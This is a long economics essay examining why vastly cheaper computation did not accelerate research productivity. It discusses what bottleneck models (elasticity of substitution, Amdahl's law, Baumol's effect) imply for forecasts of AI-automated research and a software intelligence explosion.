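# Cheap Computation, Stagnant Research Productivity, and What They Show About Bottlenecks in Research

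## The argument from cheap computation

Computation is one of the main inputs to modern research, and its price has fallen by a factor of many millions since the 1970s. Economic growth has not sped up in that time, and in most of the fields economists have measured, a unit of research effort now yields less progress than it used to. Several growth economists argue that because research did not take off when computation became almost free, cheap artificial intelligence may not make it take off either. Their critics reply that research problems got harder in the meantime, or that computers only did a narrow part of the work, in which case the record has little bearing on machines that can think.

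The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. The version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, compares today's desktop computer with the best computers of the early 1970s. Surprisingly, growth did not pick up at all. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, including through the computer age, so it has slightly less than tripled since the early 1970s. Jones's explanation is that computers invert matrices (a routine step in statistics and engineering) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

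That comparison covers the whole economy, and Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the same point about research. Much of what empirical economists do is regression analysis, the fitting of statistical relationships to data. Inverting the matrix for a single big-data regression by hand would take Jones a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute. Taken literally, that makes the computer tens of millions of times faster. Yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, so Jones concludes that other tasks must be the bottleneck. Similarly, telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers outperform the human senses almost without limit, but research has not sped up to match. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, made one step of drug design radically more productive, but in Jones's judgement it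 has not sped up drug design as a whole very much.

The regression example is vivid, but Jones gives no measure of how fast economics advances. The argument also needs a comparison with how fast economics would have advanced with pencil and paper, which nobody has observed.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Computation became vastly cheaper.
2. Research uses computation heavily.
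3. Research did not accelerate in proportion.
4. So research inputs are complements: plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the others.
5. So abundant machine intelligence will also meet bottlenecks, and research will speed up far less than the supply of intelligence grows.

Step 3 depends on how economists measure research. They usually measure research effort as spending on research divided by the wage of skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is the growth rate of some outcome, such as chip density, crop yield or economy-wide efficiency, divided by that effort. Because effort is calculated using wages, a fall in the price of computing does not by itself count as more effort. If cheaper computers had made each researcher better at the job and nothing else had changed, research productivity should have risen, but by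 the standard measures it has fallen.

Step 4 relies on the idea of a bottleneck. Conversable Economist gives the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but the weaker parts limit its speed, so strengthening the strong ones doesn't make it faster. Such parts are complements. Two brands of petrol are substitutes, because more of one makes up for less of the other. Most real inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the phrase "weak links" for its model of the economy, meaning that σ is below 1.

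The effect of σ is easiest to see with averages, an illustration Benjamin Jones also uses. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each done at level 1, and research output is some kind of average of the two. Then suppose computers do one of the tasks 100 million times better.

- With an ordinary arithmetic average, where the tasks are perfect substitutes, output rises 50-million-fold.
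- With a geometric average, where σ is exactly 1, it rises 10,000-fold.
- With a harmonic average, where σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double. No further improvement in the computers will ever get it past 2.

Jones therefore proposes testing whether progress explodes when some important task is done vastly better than before. If it does not, σ is low, probably near 0.5. No science has sped up 10,000-fold, so if computation were half of research and ideas were as easy to find as ever, σ would have to be well below 1. Both conditions are open to dispute, and much of the disagreement described below is about one or the other.

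Step 5 is a bigger leap than it looks, because the abundant and scarce inputs change. Historically, computation was abundant and human thought was scarce. In the forecast, thought becomes abundant, and the scarce inputs are whatever is left, such as laboratory experiments, physical equipment, or the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas. The lesson carries over only if complementarity is a general feature of research, not just of calculators and the people who use them. Whether it does also depends on how machines improve research. Computers got better at tasks that machines already did, but an AI system might instead raise the automation share, which is the fraction of research tasks that machines do. That could matter because a bottleneck task may stop being a bottleneck once a machine takes it over.

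### Why forecasts of AI progress depend on it

The forecast most vulnerable to this argument is that of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI software rapidly accelerate AI progress without needing more hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, the workforce produces better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. They calculate that once AI research is fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

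Whether a hundredfold workforce would bring anything close to hundredfold progress depends on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought calculated how fast AI software could improve if AI thinking grew without limit while computing power for experiments stayed fixed, giving the two inputs equal weight. If σ is 0.71, which is close to one estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, software could never improve more than about 6 times faster than today. If σ is 0.83, the limit is about 30 times, and if σ is 1, there is no limit. These values of σ differ only modestly, and economists struggle to measure σ even for factories. Forethought also doubts that the factory values apply to AI research at all. It very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10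 to 40 percent.

Davidson and Houlden make a bolder forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into one year. A strong enough bottleneck would greatly lower both probabilities.

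The same dispute runs through forecasts for the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) traces it to a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, in which growth can stay steady through endless automation because the tasks that resist improvement limit everything else, which economists call a Baumol effect. The paper also finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth, about ten times faster than today's, once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. The models therefore agree on what full substitution would do but disagree about how the economy would get there. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes to weak links most of the gap between AI companies that expect upheaval within years and economists whose papers project output only 4 percent higher by 2040.

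### Three readings of the same record

One explanation of why cheap computation did not speed up research is that research has complementary bottlenecks. On this reading, computers did their part of the work very well, but it made little difference because the parts that people do limit the pace. Both Joneses argue for this explanation. If they are right and the pattern is general, a large increase in machine intelligence would speed up research briefly, until the tasks that machines cannot do limited further gains.

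In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Charles Jones (2025) also offered a different explanation, attributing the steady 2 percent growth partly to ideas getting harder to find. An economy with only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have run into diminishing returns, so each new technology was needed to keep growth steady. Computers could therefore have helped research enormously without raising the growth rate, because the extra help went into harder problems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes easier discoveries being made first, and predicts that the pattern will hold for AI research.

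The growing difficulty of ideas is a separate problem from bottlenecks. A bottleneck caps what extra input can do at any given moment, however easy the problems are. When ideas get harder to find, progress still accelerates if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. The number of human researchers grows slowly and might not keep up, but the number of AI copies might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with separate parameters for complementarity between tasks and the growing difficulty of ideas. Research tasks are complements in every simulation, yet an explosion still occurs in 49 percent of them because AI keeps taking over more of the tasks. Step 5 therefore does not follow from step 4 alone. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it cannot be used to assess that bottleneck.

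Another possibility is that computers did too little of the work to raise research output much. If computation has a weight of 5 percent instead of half in the earlier averages, a 100-million-fold improvement raises research output only about 2.5 times, even with σ at exactly 1, where nothing caps progress. Spread over fifty years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changed. A small share can therefore produce much the same record as strong complementarity. Both factors are present in an example from the bottleneck camp. Charles Jones (2026), in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, estimates that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, since software is 2 percent of the economy. That estimate is small partly because of weak links and partly because software's share is small.

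Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, grants that σ is low but rejects their forecast. It argues that weak links slow growth only as long as they are human labour. Once machines can do those tasks, σ matters much less, so the thing to forecast is how soon that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will match a typical human at general labour. Benjamin Jones is closer to this view than one might expect. He calculates that, with σ at 0.5, AI has to take over roughly half of the research tasks that people now do before a tenfold acceleration becomes possible, however capable it is at the tasks it performs. Beyond that point, automating more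 tasks greatly reduces how capable it needs to be.

All three explanations could be partly true. A national growth rate cannot distinguish them, but more detailed evidence might. If bottlenecks are the cause, money and researchers' time should have become concentrated on the tasks that computers did not take over. If ideas are getting harder to find, research productivity should have fallen even in fields where computers matter little. If computers did too small a share of the work, progress should have sped up in the fields where they took over most of it.

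## Long-run measures of computing costs and research output

The best-known figures on the falling cost of computation come from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 computing devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with a person doing sums by hand.

### How cheap computation became

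On Nordhaus's scale, a person working by hand has a computing power of one, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two such numbers in 80 seconds. Early machines did little except add, so Nordhaus compared them by how fast they added. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, a clerk with one of its machines added up columns of figures in a sixth of the time it took by hand. Adding speed is a poor guide to what modern computers can do, so for later machines Nordhaus used formulas that also include memory and word size, and then benchmark tests in which computers compress files, play chess or recognise faces. Nordhaus linked these measures into a single index covering a century and a half.

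Errors could build up in a chain like that, so Nordhaus checked the index by timing a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Those times implied that the computer was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion according to the index.

Nordhaus estimates that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure used. In the detailed results, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold. The cost of a calculation fell about 7 trillion-fold relative to prices in general, and about 73 trillion-fold relative to wages, which rose faster than prices. The comparison with wages is probably the most relevant to research, because a laboratory can spend its money on either people or machines.

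Almost all of this happened after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the productivity of calculation grew by around 3 percent a year, much like the rest of the economy. Nordhaus used statistical tests to date the break in the trend to 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The price of computing power fell by about 36 percent a year in the decade after 1945 and by about 52 percent in the decade after 1985. Even in the slowest post-war decade, 1975 to 1985, it fell by about 19 percent a year. These rates of decline are converted from the logarithmic rates in the paper.

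These prices cover only raw operations. Nordhaus acknowledges that the index leaves out software, programming languages and networks, which scientists also need. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, but the Dell computer containing it cost $809, and the other parts were not getting cheaper nearly as fast. The US government's price index for computers, which covers whole machines, fell by roughly 18 percent a year between 1969 and 2004, or about a thousandfold in total, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell about 50-million-fold. Nordhaus thinks the official index misses much of the improvement because it contains no measure of performance, so the right figure for a working scientist is probably between the two.

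The gap makes a big difference to the argument from cheap computation. If, as before, computation is half of research and σ is exactly 1, a 50-million-fold fall in price should have raised research output about 7,000-fold, while a thousandfold fall should have raised it only about 30-fold. The absence of a 30-fold gain is still puzzling, but much less so than the absence of a 7,000-fold gain.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 by matching benchmark scores to the release prices of chips. Around 2004, chip makers lost the ability to pack in more transistors without using more power, and clock speeds stalled. The speed of chips on single tasks grew more slowly after that. But makers put more processor cores on each chip, so the amount of work a chip could do in parallel kept growing at the old rate until about 2015.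 When Coyle and Hampton include graphics processors and cloud computing, they find that the cost of computation fell rapidly until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since. They thought the decline might speed up again as cloud services and AI spread.

Productivity growth in many rich countries had already slowed in the mid-2000s, about a decade before the fall in computing costs slowed. Coyle and Hampton therefore conclude that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint" and that skills and how firms organise themselves are the more likely explanation. Their conclusion agrees with the bottleneck reading, but they reached it by elimination and did not measure how much skills or organisation held firms back.

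### How economists measure research productivity

The main evidence on research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Charles Jones, who makes the argument about inverting matrices, is one of the four authors. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

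The equation is true by definition. They test whether research productivity stays constant. Many growth models assume that it does, so in those models a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year, forever.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, their measure of wages, and call the result the effective number of researchers. Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of this literature. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (adjusted for inflation). That is 1,000 effective researchers in each year. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry actually employs 500 scientists in both years. But the other half buys $10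 million of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million in 2000, so each scientist has four times as much to work with.

The same calculation applies to money spent on computers. A laboratory with a budget worth ten salaries, which spends eight on people and two on computers, counts as ten effective researchers. If computers become a thousand times faster at the same price and the laboratory keeps spending two salaries on them, it still counts as ten. Any extra discoveries the faster computers make possible therefore raise measured research productivity, which declined despite whatever help computers gave. If Bloom and colleagues had counted computers by the operations they perform, measured effort would have risen far more and research productivity would have fallen much further.

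The reason for dividing by wages is theoretical. As an economy grows, a budget worth one salary buys more equipment. In the models that Bloom and colleagues test, this extra equipment is just enough to keep growth steady with a constant effective number of researchers, but they find that it has not been enough in practice.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The most famous case that Bloom and colleagues studied is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment manufacturers. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the doubling time stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

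The estimated rise in research effort depends on whose spending counts. It ranges from a factor of 8 to 26 across different ways of adding up the industry's spending, and is about 350 for Intel alone. A post on the blog Nintil suggested that Intel might have become inefficient and lowered the average. Its reanalysis used only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment makers, and still found an eightfold rise in effort in the two decades after 1995. Adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages made almost no difference.

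Other fields show much the same pattern in the figures of Bloom and colleagues:

| Outcome and period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009, counting seed research only | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009, adding crop protection | 5-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009, adding crop protection | 1.7-fold | none (it rose) | – |
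| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, 1968–2011, per clinical trial | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| US total factor productivity, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |

Bloom and colleagues could not find data on research spending for individual diseases, so they counted publications and clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial fell from more than 8 to just over 1. The figure had risen over the previous decade, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

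The figure for the whole economy is the broadest and the crudest. The spending behind it includes software, books and films as well as research. Effort rose 23-fold, which accounts for most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Slower growth accounts for the rest, less than a factor of two. By this measure, research productivity falls in any field where spending rises and the growth rate stays the same, whatever the reason.

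Research productivity in the whole economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, which leaves a roughly fivefold fall between the 1930s and the 1960s. Both work out at a little over 5 percent a year. The early figures are rough, but a bottleneck around computers can't explain a decline that was just as fast when hardly any researcher had a computer. Something else was making growth harder to achieve well before computation became cheap, and the trend did not visibly change when it did.

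Research productivity can fall fast in a field that is not running out of ideas especially quickly. Bloom and colleagues also calculate how much research productivity falls for each 1 percent improvement in the technology. It falls about 0.2 percent for chips and more than 3 percent for the economy as a whole. By that measure, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of anything they studied. Research productivity fell so quickly for chips because demand for better ones was so strong that firms kept spending heavily on research.

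### Has growth slowed, and has science?

Progress continued even as research productivity fell. Chip density kept doubling on schedule while research productivity in chips fell 18-fold, because research effort rose enough to offset the fall. American income per person also kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Productivity growth has been weaker since the mid-2000s, but the slowdown is far smaller than the 41-fold fall in research productivity across the economy.

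Even that weaker growth could be temporary. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in 1995 and stayed high until about 2005, and a literature review that Coyle and Hampton cite gives information technology a major role in this. Bloom and colleagues' figures also show a slight rise in research productivity across the whole economy between the 1980s and the 1990s. Concluding in 1987 that computers did nothing for growth would therefore have been premature. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology, and laboratories may too. However, fifty years is a long delay, and the faster productivity growth that began in 1995 lasted only about ten years.

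It is harder to tell whether science itself has slowed, since nobody has a good unit for scientific progress. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and pick the more important one. Clancy reports that in these comparisons, which went back to the 1940s, the scientists showed no clear preference for discoveries from more recent decades. If they judged well, the best work is about as important as it used to be, although far more people and money now go into science. This is evidence that returns to effort have fallen, but not that great discoveries have stopped.

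Clancy also calculates that before the 1970s nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes went to work published in the previous 20 years, and that the share is now closer to 50 percent. Important discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may take longer to recognise them. Staša Milojević counts distinct phrases in samples of paper titles as a sign of how many different ideas scientists are working on. The count grew from 1900 until about 2005 and has declined since.

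The most disputed measure is disruptiveness, which Park and co-authors calculate from citations. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, as though it had made that work obsolete. Park and co-authors found that the typical paper has become steadily less disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, point out that the absolute number of highly disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant, so this too is a decline relative to the volume of research. They also report the main criticism, that scientists may have changed how they cite. If authors now cite more background reading, for instance, papers will look less disruptive even when their content is just as new. The measure also implausibly rates AlphaFold as not disruptive.

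The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress has been constant or slowing by every measure that the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor could find. They call this the production-progress paradox, and they compare speeding up the writing of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bottleneck is mostly scientists' attention. Researchers can read only so many papers, and when there are too many, they fall back on the famous ones and overlook new ideas. This argument is more pessimistic than the economists', in which inputs are ordinary complements and more of the abundant one does little good. Narayanan and Kapoor think more papers do harm, because each one makes the good ones harder to find. They concede that it is less clear what is happening to total progress than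 to progress relative to inputs.

They also doubt that scientists have used up the easy discoveries. Tools keep improving, and new fields such as genetics and computer science have opened up, so there should always be easy discoveries somewhere. Nintil similarly asks why problems should get harder faster than tools get better. Particle colliders are much harder to build than Marie Curie's laboratory was, but physicists now have computers and better materials. Neither theory nor data answers the question convincingly. But new fields don't seem to have offset the decline, because research productivity also fell across the whole economy, and the economy-wide figures include everything those fields contributed.

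### Disputes over the measure

In *Must-Read*, a short blog post, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong (2017) objected to treating steady percentage growth as normal. He worked from an earlier draft that put the rise in research effort for chips at 25-fold instead of 18-fold. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. DeLong was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two once had. If output is measured in transistors instead of percentage growth, each researcher was adding more than a million times as much as before.

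Bloom and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But there are good reasons to count in percentages. A new material that lets engineers fit 5 percent more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip had a thousand or a billion. And living standards, which growth economists ultimately want to explain, have grown at a steady percentage rate.

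The objection is also much weaker outside chips. Bloom and colleagues already count new drugs and years of life saved in absolute numbers, and they still find that research productivity fell. In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity has grown by about 1.5 percent a year, so it has roughly tripled since the 1930s. Counting absolute gains would therefore reduce the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 14-fold. For chips, however, DeLong's way of counting turns a steep decline into an enormous rise, which leaves little need to explain why cheap computers failed to help.

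Other critics distrust the productivity statistics. Total factor productivity is what remains of output after accounting for labour and capital, so it reflects many things besides research. Clancy cites work by Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of its recent slowdown to people spending more on services and moving house less. Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality, and Coyle and Hampton think they have missed a good deal in computing. But for research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1960s, true productivity growth in the 2000s would have to be eight times the official figure. Measures of research productivity based on crop yields and drug approvals don't depend on the national accounts, and they mostly show the same decline.

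The most serious recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues concerns how they measure ideas. They infer ideas from growth, so anything that stops a good idea from raising output will look like a shortage of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential Census Bureau records on American firms from 1977 to 2021 to examine separately how research spending turns into patents and how patents turn into growth.

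They found no general decline at either stage. Patents per dollar of research went up. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending came with about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it came with about 4.8 percent more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. However, the growth common to all firms, regardless of their patents, slowed, especially after 2002.

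According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the 2025 version of the research, patents per research dollar rose by about 50 percent and breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, so the rise doesn't seem to come just from firms patenting more trivial things. The essay blames slow growth on markets, where less productive firms have kept customers that better firms should have won. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests other possible causes, including regulation, slower spread of ideas between firms and slower workforce growth. If something like this is right, the bottleneck comes after research. AI could then produce many ideas without much effect on growth, and the growth figures would be weak evidence of how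 well AI can do research.

The two sets of findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues measure patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. In the second stage of the Fort analysis, growth is associated with the percentage increase in a firm's patents, so a firm with 1,000 patents needs ten times as many new ones as a firm with 100 for the same increase in growth. Steady growth therefore requires more new patents each year, and more research to produce them, even if ideas are individually no harder to find and each patent costs no more than it used to. For a fixed research budget to sustain steady growth, patents per dollar would have to rise as fast as the accumulated stock of patents. Their 50 percent rise over four decades was almost certainly too slow, since research spending in these data tripled over the same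 period.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and that these might be both more important and harder to find. They also suggest that the weaker common growth may partly reflect firms learning less from one another's ideas, which would be a problem with ideas after all. Their data include weak evidence that cheap computation mattered. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, and by the 2010s firms in information, management and professional services had 66 percent. Much inventive work has evidently moved closer to software, although some of the shift may only reflect what firms choose to patent.

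### What two trends can say about cause

Measured research productivity depends on both how much researchers' tools help them and how hard the remaining problems are. It fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If no other tools improved, this could mean that computers did nothing for researchers and the problems became 8 times harder, or that computers made researchers 1,000 times more effective and the problems became 8,000 times harder. To learn anything about σ from the trends in computing costs and research productivity, you need separate evidence about how fast the problems got harder.

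The decades before computers offer a rough version of that evidence. Research productivity was already falling by about 5 percent a year between the 1930s and the 1960s. If computation is half of research and σ is 1, computers should have made researchers about 30 times more effective over the following 40 years, even with the modest official price index. For research productivity still to have fallen eightfold, problems must have become about 250 times harder, or nearly 14 percent harder each year. Difficulty would then have had to start rising almost three times as fast at about the time computers arrived. With Nordhaus's prices, the increase in difficulty would be about 27 percent a year.

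That would be quite a coincidence, and it counts against the idea that computers were both a large part of research and a good substitute for the rest of it. It isn't decisive, because before the 1960s researchers were getting help from other new tools, such as better instruments and electric power, and those may have been providing smaller gains just as computers took over. Charles Jones suggests that each new technology was needed just to keep growth at 2 percent, which would make this sort of coincidence normal.

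Even if one rules out the coincidence, the trends are consistent with either a low σ or a small role for computers. If σ were 1 and computation had a weight of only 5 percent, the fall in official computing prices would have made researchers less than 1 percent more effective each year, and the productivity statistics are far too noisy to show an effect that small. Choosing between the two explanations requires other information, such as the share of research spending that goes to computers.

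At least in chips, cheaper computation and falling research productivity partly share a cause. Computation became cheap because chip makers raised their research effort 18-fold, and Bloom and colleagues record that same increase as an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

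## What economic models predict when one research input becomes nearly free

Cheap computers may have failed to speed up research because human work still limited its pace, or because computers did too little of the work. Benjamin Jones's model of research has a separate number for each possibility, so one can calculate the expected acceleration under either.

### Research as a list of tasks

In the model, people want to improve some outcome, such as survival from a particular cancer or the efficiency of a factory, and must complete a long list of research tasks to do so. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. "Machines" includes AI and computers but also centrifuges, telescopes and particle accelerators. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest possible progress. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar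 than a person would.

Progress then follows this equation:

rate of progress = constant × Z^φ × R

Z is the current level of the outcome, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. R is research input, an average of what gets done on all the tasks. As before, σ sets the type of average. (Jones writes the strength of bottlenecks as θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ), and mostly works with θ = −1, which is σ = 0.5, the harmonic average.)

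You can predict what better machines would do from just σ and s, the share of research spending that goes to machines, without knowing what is on the list.

### The ceiling on what better machines can do

With a harmonic average, research input is inversely proportional to a sum in which each task's term is one divided by its output, so slower tasks add more to the sum. A laboratory that has spread its budget well spends on each task in proportion to what the task adds. If a third of the budget goes to machines, machine tasks make up a third of the sum.

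Now let machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do.

1. The machine tasks no longer add anything, so the sum falls to two-thirds of what it was and research input rises 1.5 times.
2. The laboratory hardly needs to spend anything on machines any more. It moves that third of its budget to the human tasks, which now get 1.5 times as much money, and research input rises 1.5 times again.

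The total gain is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times. For other values of σ below 1, the first step multiplies research input by (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) and the second by 1/(1−s). Multiplying the two gives the general formula:

maximum speed-up = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

As σ approaches 1, the exponent and the ceiling both grow without limit. Jones sets the machine share at one-third because labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in official statistics for the United States and other rich countries.

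The second step also explains why this ceiling is higher than the one in the earlier example, where two equally important tasks with σ at 0.5 could at most double output. That example fixed the effort going into each task. A laboratory that starts with its money split evenly between people and machines, and can then move it around, can reach up to 4 times its original output.

Jones assumes that wages stay the same however many researchers a laboratory hires, on the grounds that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. That is surely a fine assumption for a single laboratory. But computers reached all laboratories, and if all of them had tried to spend the savings on scientists, some of the money would have gone to higher pay instead of more scientists. The ceiling in the example is therefore probably between 1.5 and 2.25 for research as a whole.

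Most of the gain also comes early. With s at a third and σ at 0.5, machines 10 times better speed up research 1.7 times, machines 100 times better speed it up 2.04 times, and machines 10,000 times better speed it up only 2.23 times. At the rate computing prices fell just after the Second World War, a hundredfold improvement took about ten years. So if σ is 0.5, computers gave researchers nearly all the help they could give on a task within a decade or so of taking it over. The model then predicts the flat growth seen since the 1970s, but that flat growth is weak evidence about whether computers sped up research when scientists first got them.

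A third is also too large a share for AI, since a better AI model doesn't improve a microscope or a laboratory building. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the relevant share is a sixth, and the ceiling falls to 1.44 times.

All of these figures assume that machines stick to their current tasks. If they also take over human tasks, leaving people with a fraction q of what they do now, the ceiling becomes [q(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ)). With s at a third and σ at 0.5:

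| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

This formula gives Jones's threshold for a tenfold acceleration, which is roughly half of human tasks. If machines took over only that share, they would have to be infinitely good to produce the acceleration. At 60 percent of human tasks, they would have to be about 100 times better than today's machines, and at 80 percent, about 10 times better.

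### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced the same limit in the 1960s, when many of them wanted to build faster computers by running many processors in parallel. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Programmers might halve that fraction but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The whole job would therefore run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors were added.

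Amdahl's article has no equations, but others drew a rule from it. If a fraction f of a program's running time can't be sped up, the program can never run more than 1/f times faster. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. If that function became infinitely fast, the program would run four times faster.

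Jones's ceiling becomes Amdahl's law when σ is 0. The exponent is then −1, and 1−s is the part of the program that nobody has sped up. A program has to run all of its steps, and more of one can't replace another, so the only gain is the time saved. Jones cites Amdahl's law as a case of σ = 0.5, because the speeds of a program's parts combine as a harmonic average. That is correct if the inputs are fixed, but running time works like a budget, because time saved on one part automatically goes to the rest. For a laboratory that can move money between inputs, σ = 0.5 is therefore a less restrictive assumption than Amdahl's law, which would limit the speed-up in the example to 1.5 times instead of 2.25.

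Massively parallel computers turned out to be useful, although Amdahl's law had seemed to prove them pointless. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson 1988) reports tests at Sandia National Laboratories on a machine with 1,024 processors. The three programs spent between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of their time on sequential work, so Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times, but Gustafson's team measured 1,016 to 1,021 times. The measured speed-ups were higher because people with a bigger computer run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, rather than the same problem faster, and the sequential part hardly grows. If the running time is held fixed instead of the problem size, the speed-up is a weighted arithmetic average of 1 and the number of processors, which is the formula for perfect substitutes.

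Scientists have used cheap computing in much the same way, by running larger simulations and analysing larger datasets. But Gustafson measured the amount of computation done, which is sensible for a computer but a poor measure of research, because a simulation with a thousand times as many grid points is rarely a thousand times as informative. How much a larger calculation makes up for a missing theory or experiment depends on σ, which can't be estimated from Gustafson's measurements.

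They do show that assuming a fixed list of tasks is risky, and the assumption can also be wrong in the other direction. The economist Bronwyn Hall notes in comments on Jones's paper that new tools can create new work for people, which keeps the machines' share of tasks from rising.

### Baumol's effect across the economy

Even if research sped up in some fields, economic growth might not. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a sector where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and one where it can't rise much. His extreme example of the second was a horn quintet. A half-hour piece takes five musicians half an hour each, and audiences would not want it played faster.

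Wages have to rise in both sectors, or the musicians will leave for the factories. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want the two in the same proportions, a growing share of workers has to move into the stagnant sector. Overall growth in Baumol's model equals productivity growth in the progressive sector multiplied by that sector's share of workers, which shrinks towards zero. Suppose half of all workers start in the progressive sector and their productivity grows by 4 percent a year. The economy at first grows by 2 percent a year. After fifty years, only 12 percent of workers are still in the progressive sector, and the economy grows by less than 0.5 percent a year.

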